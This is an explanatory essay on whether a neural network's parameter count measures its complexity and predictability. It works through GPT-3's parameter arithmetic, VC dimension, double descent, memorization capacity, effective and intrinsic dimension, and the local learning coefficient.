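# Parameter count as a measure of a neural network's complexity and predictability

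## Parameters, complexity and what there is to predict

A neural network's parameter count is the number of values in it that training adjusts. Developers often quote it to describe a model's size. By this measure, language models, which continue a text by predicting what comes next, grew very quickly. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) listed a series of earlier models that grew from 100 million to 17 billion parameters, and introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

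Many people take such totals as a sign that nobody can foresee what a network will do. They argue that more parameters make a network more complex, and that more complexity makes it less predictable. Writers often assume the first claim in their choice of words. Quanta Magazine (2023), for example, explained that a new network design had let researchers scale up the "complexity" of language models by adding parameters, among other changes. Marcus Arvan made both claims in a January 2025 opinion piece for Scientific American, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He attributed the basic difficulty to scale, writing that language models are vastly more complex than chess and that ChatGPT has about 1.75 trillion parameters (his figure).

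Whether the argument holds depends on what "complex" means and what one hopes to predict. To answer either question, we first need to explain what a parameter is.

### What a parameter is and how training sets it

In *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, the first chapter of his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen uses a single artificial neuron to decide whether someone should go to a cheese festival. Its three inputs are whether the weather is good, whether a partner will come and whether public transport is near, each 1 for yes or 0 for no. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "go" if the sum exceeds a threshold. With weights of 6, 2 and 2 and a threshold of 5, it outputs "go" only when the weather is good, since the other two inputs together reach only 4. With a threshold of 3, a partner and nearby transport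 are enough, even in bad weather. Engineers usually write the threshold with its sign reversed and call it the bias. This neuron therefore has four parameters, three weights and a bias, and changing the bias alone produced a different rule.

A network consists of many such neurons in layers, where the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Nielsen's networks use a smooth curve instead of the hard threshold, so a neuron outputs 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the weighted sum plus the bias. With a smooth curve, a slight change to a weight causes only a slight change in the output, so during training a computer can work out which small changes would help.

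Training starts from random weights and biases. The computer runs the network on examples with known answers and calculates a number, the loss, for how far the outputs are from the right ones. It then works out for every parameter how the loss would change if that parameter rose a little, and moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For a weight w and a loss C, the step is

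w → w − η × ∂C/∂w

where the learning rate η fixes the size of the step. A person chooses η. Nobody chooses the individual weights, which are whatever many repetitions of this step leave behind.

Nielsen's main example is a network that reads handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, which feed 100 neurons in a middle layer, which in turn feed 10 output neurons, one for each digit. Every neuron has a connection to every neuron in the layer before it, and the count follows directly:

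- 784 × 100 = 78,400 weights into the middle layer, plus 100 biases
- 100 × 10 = 1,000 weights into the output layer, plus 10 biases

Nielsen trained a network with 79,510 parameters on 50,000 images, and after 30 passes through them it classified 96.59% of the test images correctly. Nielsen then lowered the learning rate from 3.0 to 0.001 and trained the same design, with the same number of parameters, on the same images. After 30 passes it classified 21.42% correctly, slightly worse than a crude rule based only on how dark an image is (22.25%). A smaller version with 30 neurons in the middle layer has 23,860 parameters, less than a third as many, and its accuracy peaked at 95.42% with the learning rate of 3.0.

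### Counting a large language model

GPT-3 is far behind the models of 2026, but OpenAI published its dimensions, so anyone can check its parameter count. It is a transformer, the design Quanta Magazine was referring to, and processes all the words of a passage in parallel. The network splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's width. Each layer has an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

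Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a rule for the total. The attention part of a layer holds four square tables of weights, each of size width × width. The feed-forward part expands each token's list to four times its length and then shrinks it back, which takes another 2 × 4 = 8 tables' worth. The sum is 12 × width² per layer, or

N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

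if one leaves out the biases and a few other small terms. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, and the rule gives 173.9 billion. Most of the small gap between this and the official figure comes from the embeddings, the tables that turn each token and its position into a list of numbers in the first place. The breakdown below assumes that GPT-3 has the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens that Kaplan and colleagues used for their own models, and it sets GPT-3 beside the smallest model in the same family.

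| Part | Rule | GPT-3 Small (12 layers, width 768) | GPT-3 (96 layers, width 12,288) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 4 × layers × width² | 28.3 million | 58.0 billion |
| Feed-forward | 8 × layers × width² | 56.6 million | 116.0 billion |
| Embeddings | (vocabulary + context length) × width | 40.2 million | 0.6 billion |
| Total | | 125.1 million | 174.6 billion |

The totals agree with the more exact figures that Brown and colleagues list, 125 million and 174.6 billion.

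A network's parameter count depends on which parameters are included. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their definition of model size because models of different depths then fell on a single trend. The later Chinchilla study of the same question counted all parameters, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out. Excluding embeddings lowers GPT-3's count by less than half a percent, but GPT-3 Small's by about a third. Some other designs use only part of the network for each token, so their total and active parameter counts also differ.

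### Loss, training compute, seeds and downstream tasks

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6. Pretraining loss is this average for a model that has learned to predict ordinary text.

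Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common approximation is C = 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a prediction, which accounts for 2 of the 6. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which accounts for the other 4. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so its run took about 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion = 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The same amount of compute could have trained a model half the size on twice as much text, so parameter count alone does not determine training compute.

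A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs with the same design and data but different seeds finish with different weights. For this reason, Nielsen warns readers that their results will not quite match his. He reports the best of three runs and adds that readers who tried the 100-neuron network found that some runs came out quite a bit worse.

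A downstream task tests a particular skill, as opposed to the next-token prediction that a language model trains on. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on many downstream tasks, including translation, question answering, three-digit arithmetic and unscrambling words. They did not train the model further for any of these. Its input included an instruction and, in many of the tests, a few worked examples.

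### What "complex" can mean

*Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) surveys how researchers have tried to measure the complexity of neural networks, and distinguishes two meanings of the term. Expressive capacity is the range of functions that an architecture could fit under some setting of its parameters. Effective complexity is how intricate the function computed by a particular trained network is.

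Their illustration is the formula ax² + bx + c, which has three parameters and cannot produce anything more complicated than a parabola, whatever their values. That limit is its capacity. If a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1, the formula becomes x + 1, a straight line, but it still has three parameters. In general, an architecture's capacity is the upper limit of the complexities of the functions it can compute, and any particular trained network may fall well short of it. If all 79,510 parameters of the digit network were zero, every output neuron would produce one half for every image, so the network would compute a constant despite having the same parameter count as before.

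The first step of the argument is fairly well supported for capacity. A deeper network of the same kind can do whatever a shallower one can, because its extra layers could pass their input on unchanged. The step is less well supported for the learned function. Hu and colleagues describe a network's design and size as setting the range of complexity open to it, while the training method and data determine where in that range the learned function falls. The same network will learn a much simpler function from examples that a straight boundary can separate than from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Hu and colleagues also think the number of trainable parameters is a very limited measure of complexity for deep networks, since these often have many more parameters than they need.

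A third meaning of complexity is how many of the network's internal parts interact. Two parts interact when the effect of one depends on the state of the other. In a plain weighted sum of 784 pixels, no parts interact, because each pixel's contribution is the same whatever the values of the other 783. A longer sum is therefore no harder to follow. If a layer of neurons with smooth thresholds is added between the pixels and the output, the effect of darkening one pixel depends on the rest of the image. People have this meaning in mind when they compare networks to complex adaptive systems such as economies. It can differ from the other two meanings, since many interacting parts may still produce a simple function overall.

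### What one might want to predict

"Predictable" is no less ambiguous. People who worry about large networks, or who plan to build them, may want to know any of the following:

- the loss that a planned model will reach, before anyone has trained it
- the abilities that the model will have, for instance its scores on downstream tasks
- whether a second training run, with the same design and data but another seed, would give the same result
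- the answer that one finished model will give to one particular input

For the last of these, a prediction has to be made without running the model on that input, because anyone who has the weights can run it and see the result.

A forecaster who can predict one of these may be unable to predict another. Suppose a language model trains only on a record of fair coin tosses and learns to give "heads" and "tails" a probability of one half each. Its loss on further tosses is 0.69, which a forecaster could have predicted before training began. But if the program samples each word from those probabilities, no forecaster will do better than chance at predicting the next word. This would be true however small the model was, so its size isn't what makes the words hard to predict.

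Loss can also fail to predict specific abilities. Brown and colleagues note that loss correlates well with performance on many downstream tasks, and they found that most of their scores rose fairly smoothly with model size. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, and GPT-3's results on some closely related word puzzles varied widely. It correctly removed stray symbols from words 66.9% of the time, restored words with cycled letters 38.6% of the time, and restored words spelled backwards 0.4% of the time. Even an exact forecast of the loss would not have been enough to predict these differences.

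For the digit network, predicting the accuracy of a repeated run is different from predicting the answer to a single input. If two training runs with different seeds both end at 96.59% accuracy, each network gets 341 of the 10,000 test images wrong. The networks might give the same wrong answers on the same images, or their errors might not overlap at all, in which case they disagree on 682 images. In either case, even a perfect forecast of the accuracy wouldn't help someone predict how the second network will classify a particular smudged 7. Someone with the second network's weights can compute that answer with 79,400 multiplications and some additions, but the calculation doesn't show how accurate a network ten times the size would be.

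## What a network of a given size could fit

Of the three meanings of complexity, capacity is most closely related to parameter count. Scientists worried about the number of parameters in their models long before large neural networks existed, because a formula with enough adjustable numbers can match data that it doesn't explain.

In 1953 Dyson took his group's calculations of how mesons scatter off protons to the physicist Enrico Fermi, whose measurements they matched well (Dyson, 2004). Fermi asked how many arbitrary parameters the calculations used, and Dyson said four. Fermi replied that the mathematician John von Neumann used to say he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make its trunk wiggle with a fifth. Dyson later thought Fermi was right. No theory of these forces could have been adequate before the discovery of quarks, so the close match was not evidence for his theory.

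The physicists Mayer, Khairy and Howard eventually drew the elephant in *Drawing an elephant with four complex parameters* (2010). The real and imaginary parts of each complex number serve as separate coefficients, so their four parameters amount to eight real numbers.

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike turned the worry into a formula in 1974. MathWorld's *Akaike Information Criterion* gives it as

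AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

where k is the number of parameters estimated from the data and L is the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the data once those parameters have their best values. A statistician compares several models of the same data and prefers the one with the smallest AIC. Suppose a straight line with k = 3 reaches ln L = −100 and a wavier curve with k = 6 reaches −98. The curve fits better, but its AIC is 208 and the line's is 206, so the statistician keeps the line. An extra parameter is worth having only if it raises ln L by more than 1, which means making the data about 2.7 times as probable.

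### VC dimension

Akaike's formula adds the same penalty for every parameter, whatever the parameter does. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published a direct measure of capacity for rules that sort inputs into two classes. A family of rules "shatters" a set of m points if, for each of the 2^m ways to label them, some rule in the family produces that labelling. The family's VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

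The rules "positive if x is greater than t" form a simple family with one parameter, t. The family shatters any single point, since t can lie on either side of that point. It can't shatter two points, because no value of t makes the smaller one positive and the larger one negative. Its VC dimension is therefore 1.

An artificial neuron with two inputs and a hard threshold has three parameters and splits the plane along a straight line. If three points form a triangle, a line can produce any of the eight possible labellings. No arrangement of four points allows every labelling. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. The neuron's VC dimension, the largest number of points that can be arranged so that every labelling is possible, is therefore 3. In general, a neuron with d inputs has d + 1 parameters and a VC dimension of d + 1, so a single neuron's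 parameter count equals its capacity by this measure.

If the training examples greatly outnumber a network's VC dimension, the error rate on those examples will very probably be close to the error rate on new examples from the same source, whichever rule the training picks. If they don't, this guarantee doesn't hold, although the error on new examples may still be low.

For whole networks the calculation is harder. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, studied networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For the largest VC dimension possible with W parameters in L layers, they proved that

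c × W × L × log(W/L) ≤ VC dimension ≤ C × W × L × log W

where c and C are fixed constants. Apart from the logarithms, capacity is proportional to parameters times depth. With the number of layers fixed, doubling the parameters slightly more than doubles the upper bound. Two networks with equal parameter counts can still differ in capacity if one is deeper. With hard-threshold neurons this effect of depth disappears, and the largest possible VC dimension grows as W log W.

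The proof of the lower bound shows that deep networks can gain extra capacity by storing many labels in each weight. Bartlett and his co-authors wrote the labels into the binary digits of the weights. The first layer of their network selects a weight, and the later layers read out its digits. By their formula, a network that stores 100 labels in each of 10,000 weights uses 20,882 parameters in 103 layers. Its VC dimension is at least one million, or about 48 for every parameter.

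Those weights need 100 bits each, however, while programmers usually store a weight in 16 or 32. A network of W weights with b bits each has at most 2^(bW) different settings, so it can compute at most that many functions and shatter at most bW points.

### Where count and capacity come apart

If its precision is unlimited, a single parameter can be enough to fit any labeling of arbitrarily many suitably chosen points. For example, a rule with one parameter, w, could label a number x positive if sin(wx) is positive and negative otherwise. Setting w = π labels the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 all positive. Adding 10π to w makes the first point negative, adding 100π the second and adding 1,000π the third, each without changing the other two labels.

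| Labels for 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 | w |
|---|---|
| +, +, + | π |
| −, +, + | 11π |
| +, −, + | 101π |
| +, +, − | 1,001π |
| −, −, + | 111π |
| −, +, − | 1,011π |
| +, −, − | 1,101π |
| −, −, − | 1,111π |

With w = 101π, for instance, the three products wx are 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π. The first is just over five full turns, so its sine is positive. The second is just over half a turn, so its sine is negative, and the third is less than half a turn, so its sine is positive again. A fourth point at 0.0001 would need one more digit in the multiple of π, as would each point after it. Because points can be added this way without limit, the family has an infinite VC dimension with only one parameter.

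*Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) used a similar trick to reproduce drawings, small images and a voice recording with a one-parameter formula. The parameter's digits contain all the data, so 1,000 numbers at 8 bits each require about 2,400 decimal digits. The formula learns nothing about the data and so does not generalize, as Boué confirms on a time series. He takes the example as a reason to doubt parameter counting, but it is a weaker reason once precision is fixed. If w had to fit in 32 bits, the sine rule couldn't shatter more than 32 points.

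The opposite case is a network with many parameters and little capacity. Suppose a network has 10 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output, with no biases, and that every unit simply outputs its weighted sum. It has 10 × 1,000 + 1,000 × 1 = 11,000 weights. But the first input reaches the output only through 1,000 products of two weights, one for each hidden unit, and these add up to a single number. The same is true of the other nine inputs. The whole network is therefore

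output = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₁₀x₁₀

and anyone could replace it with ten coefficients. With a million hidden units it would have 11 million weights and compute exactly the same range of functions. If the sign of the output decides the class, the VC dimension is 10 in both cases.

Akaike's k is the number of parameters that can vary independently in their effect on the model. Here there are ten, so the right penalty is 20, whereas counting every weight would give 22,000. Practical networks avoid the collapse by putting a nonlinear step between layers. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) points out that without this step, a network is only a large linear model in factored form.

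### Small weights and random labels

Nielsen's digit network had more parameters than training images and still classified nearly all new images correctly. Peter Bartlett offered an explanation for results of this kind in 1998, in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, whose subtitle states that the size of the weights is more important than the size of the network. He considered networks with one hidden layer of smooth-threshold neurons, in which the weights into any neuron add up to at most A (ignoring their signs). With n inputs and m training examples, he proved that the probability of misclassifying a new input is at most an error estimate from the training data plus roughly

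A³ × √(log n / m)

The guarantee does not depend on the number of hidden neurons, so adding a million of them would not weaken it as long as A stayed the same. Doubling A, however, makes the extra term eight times as large. The result is more useful for showing what matters than for calculating an error rate. With A = 10 and the digit network's 784 inputs and 50,000 images, the term is about 11.5, which makes the limit uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1.

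In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave clear evidence of the gap between theory and practice. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training. They replaced every training label with a class chosen at random, so the labels no longer had any relation to the images, and trained standard image networks as before. One network with 1,649,402 parameters matched the random labels on 100% of the training images, but its accuracy on new images was 9.78%, about what guessing would give. With the true labels and the same settings, the same architecture also reached 100% on the training images, but 85.75% on new ones.

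A plain network with three hidden layers fitted the random labels perfectly too. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network reached 95.20% accuracy on randomly labelled training images. The researchers also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For 50,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, that is 102,352 weights, far fewer than their networks had.

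These networks could fit almost anything, but their capacity did little to determine what training produced. The network that classified new photographs well and the one that did no better than chance had the same design and parameter count, and therefore the same VC dimension. A bound that depends only on those quantities cannot guarantee low error for the first network, because it would also have to guarantee low error for the second.

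### Double descent

In the classical view, error on new data should follow a U shape as a model grows. A small model is too simple to capture the pattern, while a large one has enough parameters to fit the noise as well. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, extended the curve past the point where the model fits its training data perfectly. In one experiment they trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 images of handwritten digits. As the networks grew, the error on new images fell, rose to a peak and fell again, a pattern they named double descent. The peak came at about 50 hidden neurons, or near 40,000 parameters, which is the number of training images times the ten outputs.

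At the peak, the network can only just fit every example, and matching the oddities in the data distorts the function it learns. A larger network can fit the same examples in many ways, and Belkin and his co-authors suggest that training tends to produce a smoother fit. Other researchers explain the second descent by effective dimension, the number of directions in parameter space that the training data determine.

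In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same curve in modern architectures. They trained an 18-layer image network at many widths on CIFAR-10, with 15% of the training images deliberately mislabeled. The error on new images peaked at about the width where the networks became able to fit the whole training set, including the wrong labels. The peak's location depended on the data and the training procedure as well as on the parameter count. In a translation experiment, some models of intermediate size did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000, because the additional sentences moved the peak to their size.

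Adding parameters can thus improve a network's performance on new data, then worsen it, then improve it again. A forecaster can't tell which will happen from the parameter count alone. They also need to know how the count compares with what the network can fit when trained in that way.

### Bits stored per parameter

The best modern evidence for counting parameters comes from measurements of how much language models can memorize. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) separated memorization from general learning by training models on random data, which has no general patterns to learn. Each training example was a sequence of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Picking one of 2,048 equally likely tokens takes 11 bits, or yes-or-no choices, so each sequence contains 704 bits.

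After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to write down the same sequences using the model. A token takes −log₂ p bits if the model gives it probability p, which is 11 bits for a model that has memorized nothing and close to 0 for one that has memorized the token. The difference between the original length and the shortened one is the amount of information the model has stored. They trained models with the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3, at sizes from 100,000 to 20 million parameters, for a million steps each and with five random seeds per dataset size. The stored information rose as the datasets grew and then levelled off, and they took the highest value as the model's capacity.

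Capacity grew almost in proportion to parameter count, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The detailed results cover models from 80,400 to 6.86 million parameters, an 85-fold range. With 16-bit numbers, the ratio stayed between 2.86 and 3.94 bits per parameter and averaged 3.51. Switching to 32-bit numbers raised the average only to 3.83. Ordinary training evidently makes little use of the extra digits, so the sine rule, though mathematically correct, is a poor guide to real networks.

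Morris and colleagues note that these figures are lower bounds, since training may miss a setting of the weights that would store more. A random choice among ten classes contains 3.3 bits, so the random labels in the CIFAR-10 experiment came to about 166,000 bits. That is roughly a tenth of a bit for each of the network's parameters, so it isn't surprising that the network could fit them. A language model with 8 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens would have room for only about one bit per 500 tokens, at roughly 3.6 bits per parameter, so it could not memorize most of its training text.

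When the researchers switched from random tokens to real text, small datasets were mostly memorized at first. —

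## How many of its parameters a trained network uses

A trained network may rely on only a fraction of its parameters. The network of 11,000 weights that reduces to ten coefficients is an extreme case, since changing its weights doesn't affect its output if those ten coefficients stay the same. Practical networks don't reduce so neatly, but researchers have several ways to discount the parameters that have little effect.

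Checking the weights one at a time isn't enough to count how many a network uses. For example, the loss (a + b − 1)² depends on the parameters a and b only through their sum. At the minimum, changing either one alone raises the loss, but raising a and lowering b by the same amount has no effect. Researchers therefore count directions in parameter space, where a direction specifies how much each parameter changes relative to the others. The loss in this example depends on only one direction, the one that changes a and b equally.

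### Curvature of the loss

Training ends near a minimum of the loss. From there, moving the parameters a small distance s in some direction raises the loss by about ½ × e × s², where e is the curvature in that direction. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss for every pair of parameters. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, with as many directions as parameters. If the loss is (a + b − 1)², the eigenvalues are 4 in the direction that raises a and b equally, and 0 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount.

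Real networks have many eigenvalues that are tiny without being zero, so effective dimension gives each direction partial credit:

effective dimension = sum of e / (e + z) over all eigenvalues e

where z is a fixed positive constant. A direction much steeper than z counts for almost 1, and a much flatter one for almost 0.

The fraction has a statistical meaning, which David MacKay applied to neural networks in 1992. Suppose the loss is the negative log-probability of the data, and a statistician's prior uncertainty about the position along some direction has variance 1/z. The data reduce the variance to 1/(e + z), so they remove a fraction e/(e + z) of the original variance.

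Take a network with 100 parameters, whose eigenvalues are 100, 10, 1 and ninety-seven of 0.01.

| Eigenvalue | Directions | Contribution if z = 1 | Contribution if z = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 97 | 0.96 | 48.50 |
| Total | 100 | 3.36 | 51.49 |

The effective dimension depends heavily on z, a threshold that a person chooses. It is about 3.4 with z = 1 and about 51 with z = 0.01.

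The effective dimension also depends on how the network is parameterized. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it divides the curvature along the incoming weights by 100 and multiplies it by 100 along the outgoing weights. If a rescaling multiplied the curvature of the 97 flat directions in the table by 100 and left the other three alone, the effective dimension at z = 1 would rise from 3.4 to 51, even though the network's outputs would be the same.

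Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, showed that moving a network's weights along flat directions can have little effect on its predictions. They trained a classifier with 2,181 parameters on 1,000 points in a plane. They shifted its weights within the 500 flattest directions by half the length of the whole weight vector, and no point's predicted label changed. A shift about a hundredth of that size within the three steepest directions substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

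The same researchers trained 18-layer image networks of many widths on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The loss on new images showed double descent. Once the networks were wide enough to bring the training loss close to zero, the loss on new images and the effective dimension fell together as width increased. The widest networks had a lower effective dimension and predicted better than narrower ones that could only just fit the data, despite having more parameters. In a second experiment, which also varied depth, wide and shallow networks tended to have a high effective dimension and do badly on new images, while deeper ones tended to have a lower effective dimension and do better. This goes against the argument from size, since adding parameters reduced the number of directions that the data pinned down.

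Maddox and colleagues recommend the measure only for comparing networks that share a parameterisation and have a low training loss. It also takes a lot of computation. The Hessian of a network with 10 million parameters has 100 trillion entries, so they estimated only 100 eigenvalues for the large networks. Each eigenvalue adds less than 1 to the measure, so their figures for these networks had to be below 100. But they found a similar pattern in small networks for which they could compute every eigenvalue.

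### A recount for double descent

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) argues that in simpler models the second descent comes from counting the wrong parameters. It re-examines experiments that Belkin and colleagues ran alongside their neural network experiments. One used decision trees, which ask a series of questions to sort each input into a "leaf" and output the average label of the training examples there. A tree can't have more leaves than training examples. To keep adding parameters beyond that point, Belkin and colleagues averaged more and more trees, and the second descent began exactly where they switched from adding leaves to adding trees.

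When Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately, the double descent disappeared. Adding leaves gave either the classical U-shaped error curve or one that fell and levelled off, and adding trees only lowered the error. Changing the point at which they switched from adding leaves to adding trees could move the peak or remove it.

Their recount uses the fact that all of these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels. With n examples,

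prediction = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ

where the y's are the labels and the s's are weights that depend on the input. The effective number of parameters is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the inputs of interest. For ordinary linear regression with fewer parameters than examples, this gives the usual parameter count on the training inputs.

Suppose a tree is trained on 10,000 examples and has one in each leaf. For each prediction it copies a single label, so one weight is 1, the rest are 0 and the count is 10,000. If 100 such trees each copy a different label, their average gives those 100 labels a weight of 0.01 each. The squared weights add up to 0.01 and the count drops to 100, although the trees have a million leaves in total.

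Curth and colleagues found the same thing for trees, linear regression and boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. The effective number of parameters never rose after the switch, and when they plotted error on new data against it, the curves were U-shaped. Calculating this number takes little compute for these methods, because formulas give the weights directly. It also stays the same if the same fitting procedure is written with different parameters, because it measures how predictions respond to labels. But they didn't test deep networks, and they leave open whether a similar recount would work there.

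Curth and colleagues also dispute the explanation that Maddox and colleagues gave for linear regression. Maddox and colleagues fitted 200 data points with a growing number of features and reported that effective dimension mirrored the double descent in the error. Curth and colleagues object that effective dimension does not fall once features outnumber data points. The algebra supports this objection for a squared loss, because adding a feature can raise the Hessian's eigenvalues but never lower them. The sum of e/(e + z) therefore can't fall unless z or the scale of the features also changes.

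### Training in a random subspace

One can also ask how few adjustable numbers would have been enough for training to succeed. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, begin with random starting values for all D parameters and a fixed random table P with D rows and d columns. Training adjusts only a list v of d numbers, which determines all the parameters:

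parameters = starting values + P × v

Training can change every parameter, but the parameters together must stay within a random d-dimensional slice of parameter space. Repeating the training with larger and larger d gives the intrinsic dimension, which is the smallest d at which the network reaches a chosen share, by convention 90%, of its performance under unrestricted training.

A random slice can work because good settings are often plentiful. If they form a line in three-dimensional space, a random plane will almost always cross it, but a random line will almost always miss. If a good setting must satisfy only k independent linear conditions, a random slice needs k dimensions to contain one. So if a loss depends on 1,000 parameters only through the sums of ten groups, its intrinsic dimension is 10. On a toy problem of this kind, Li and colleagues found that training succeeded once the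 slice had 10 dimensions.

Some networks can be trained in far fewer dimensions than they have parameters. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) tested two kinds of network that solve physical equations. Both reached the same loss when trained in a 10-dimensional slice of their parameter space as when all their parameters were trained, though training in the slice took longer.

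Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to fine-tuning, which trains a finished language model further on a particular task. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model with more than 300 million parameters, by adjusting only 200 numbers, and reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Larger models tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension than smaller ones after the same number of pretraining updates.

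These 200 numbers measure how much RoBERTa had to change, and most of what it had learned about language was already in its starting values. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes the relation between this figure and the effective dimension of the whole pretrained model as unclear. The result is still useful because it predicts that a developer can adapt a large model with few resources. It helped lead to low-rank adaptation, now a widespread fine-tuning method that trains far fewer numbers than the model has.

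Each value of d requires its own training run, and a table with 300 million rows and 200 columns would have 60 billion entries. The measured intrinsic dimension also depends on the training method. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that a slice may contain a good setting that the optimiser fails to find, and that the estimate changes with the loss threshold. In its experiments, deleting the smallest weights and retraining the rest often achieved a low loss with fewer parameters than a random slice needed, so the intrinsic dimension isn't the smallest number of parameters that could achieve that loss.

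Rescaling the parameters doesn't change the result for the toy problem, because a stretched random slice still crosses the good settings once it has 10 dimensions. In practice, rescaling can change the measured value because it alters which directions the optimiser moves along fastest.

### The volume of near-optimal parameters

Effective dimension needs a value for z, and intrinsic dimension needs a target such as 90%. The local learning coefficient (LLC) avoids a fixed cut-off by describing a rate. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose parameters are partly redundant. Consider all the parameter settings near the trained one whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly as

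volume ∝ ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the LLC. A logarithmic factor can multiply this without affecting λ.

Two losses with two parameters each illustrate the difference. For the loss a² + b², the settings with loss at most ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. For the loss a²b², they form a cross along the two axes, because the loss is zero whenever either parameter is zero. Within the square where a and b run from −1 to 1, the cross has area 4√ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so λ = ½.

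| ε | Area where a² + b² ≤ ε | Area where a²b² ≤ ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 |

At the centre of the cross, every second derivative of a²b² is zero, so the effective dimension there is 0 for any z. The loss still rises if both parameters change, and the LLC reflects that rise.

A direction in which the loss rises as the square of the distance adds ½ to the LLC, one in which it rises as the fourth power adds ¼, and a completely flat one adds nothing. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) explains that the LLC is d/2 if the data determine all d parameters in the ordinary way, and that it can be smaller for other models. Stretching the parameters multiplies the volume by a constant but doesn't change the exponent, so the true LLC, unlike effective dimension, doesn't depend on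 the parameters' scale.

Urdshals and colleagues connect the LLC to description length. They prove that, for n independent data points and a model able to match their source, there is a code in which describing the model takes about λ × log₂ n bits, where λ is the LLC. With a million data points, log₂ n is about 20. A model with 1,000 fully determined parameters has an LLC of 500, so describing it takes about 10,000 bits. If redundancy reduced its LLC to 50, the description would need only about 1,000 bits.

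### Estimates for language models

Researchers can't directly measure a volume in a billion dimensions, so they use sampling. A program starts at the trained weights, takes noisy training steps with a pull back towards the start, and records the average rise in loss. Researchers multiply this average by a constant to get the estimate. The same constant sets how strongly the sampling is weighted towards low loss. With the right constant, each steep quadratic direction adds ½ to the estimate.

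Urdshals and colleagues did this for Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Their LLC estimates were on the order of hundreds, whereas the largest model's LLC would have been 3.45 billion if the data had pinned down every parameter. But they list these values as unrealistic and know that the sampler's settings affect them. They therefore compare stages of one model's training under identical settings, so we can't tell from their figures how the LLC grows with model size.

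As a check, they compared the estimates with how coarsely they could round each model's weights before its loss rose by 0.5. Models with a higher LLC needed finer rounding. Over the training stages they included in their fits, the relation was nearly linear (R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). But the LLC and the precision the weights need both rise during training, so their close agreement may partly reflect how long the model had trained.

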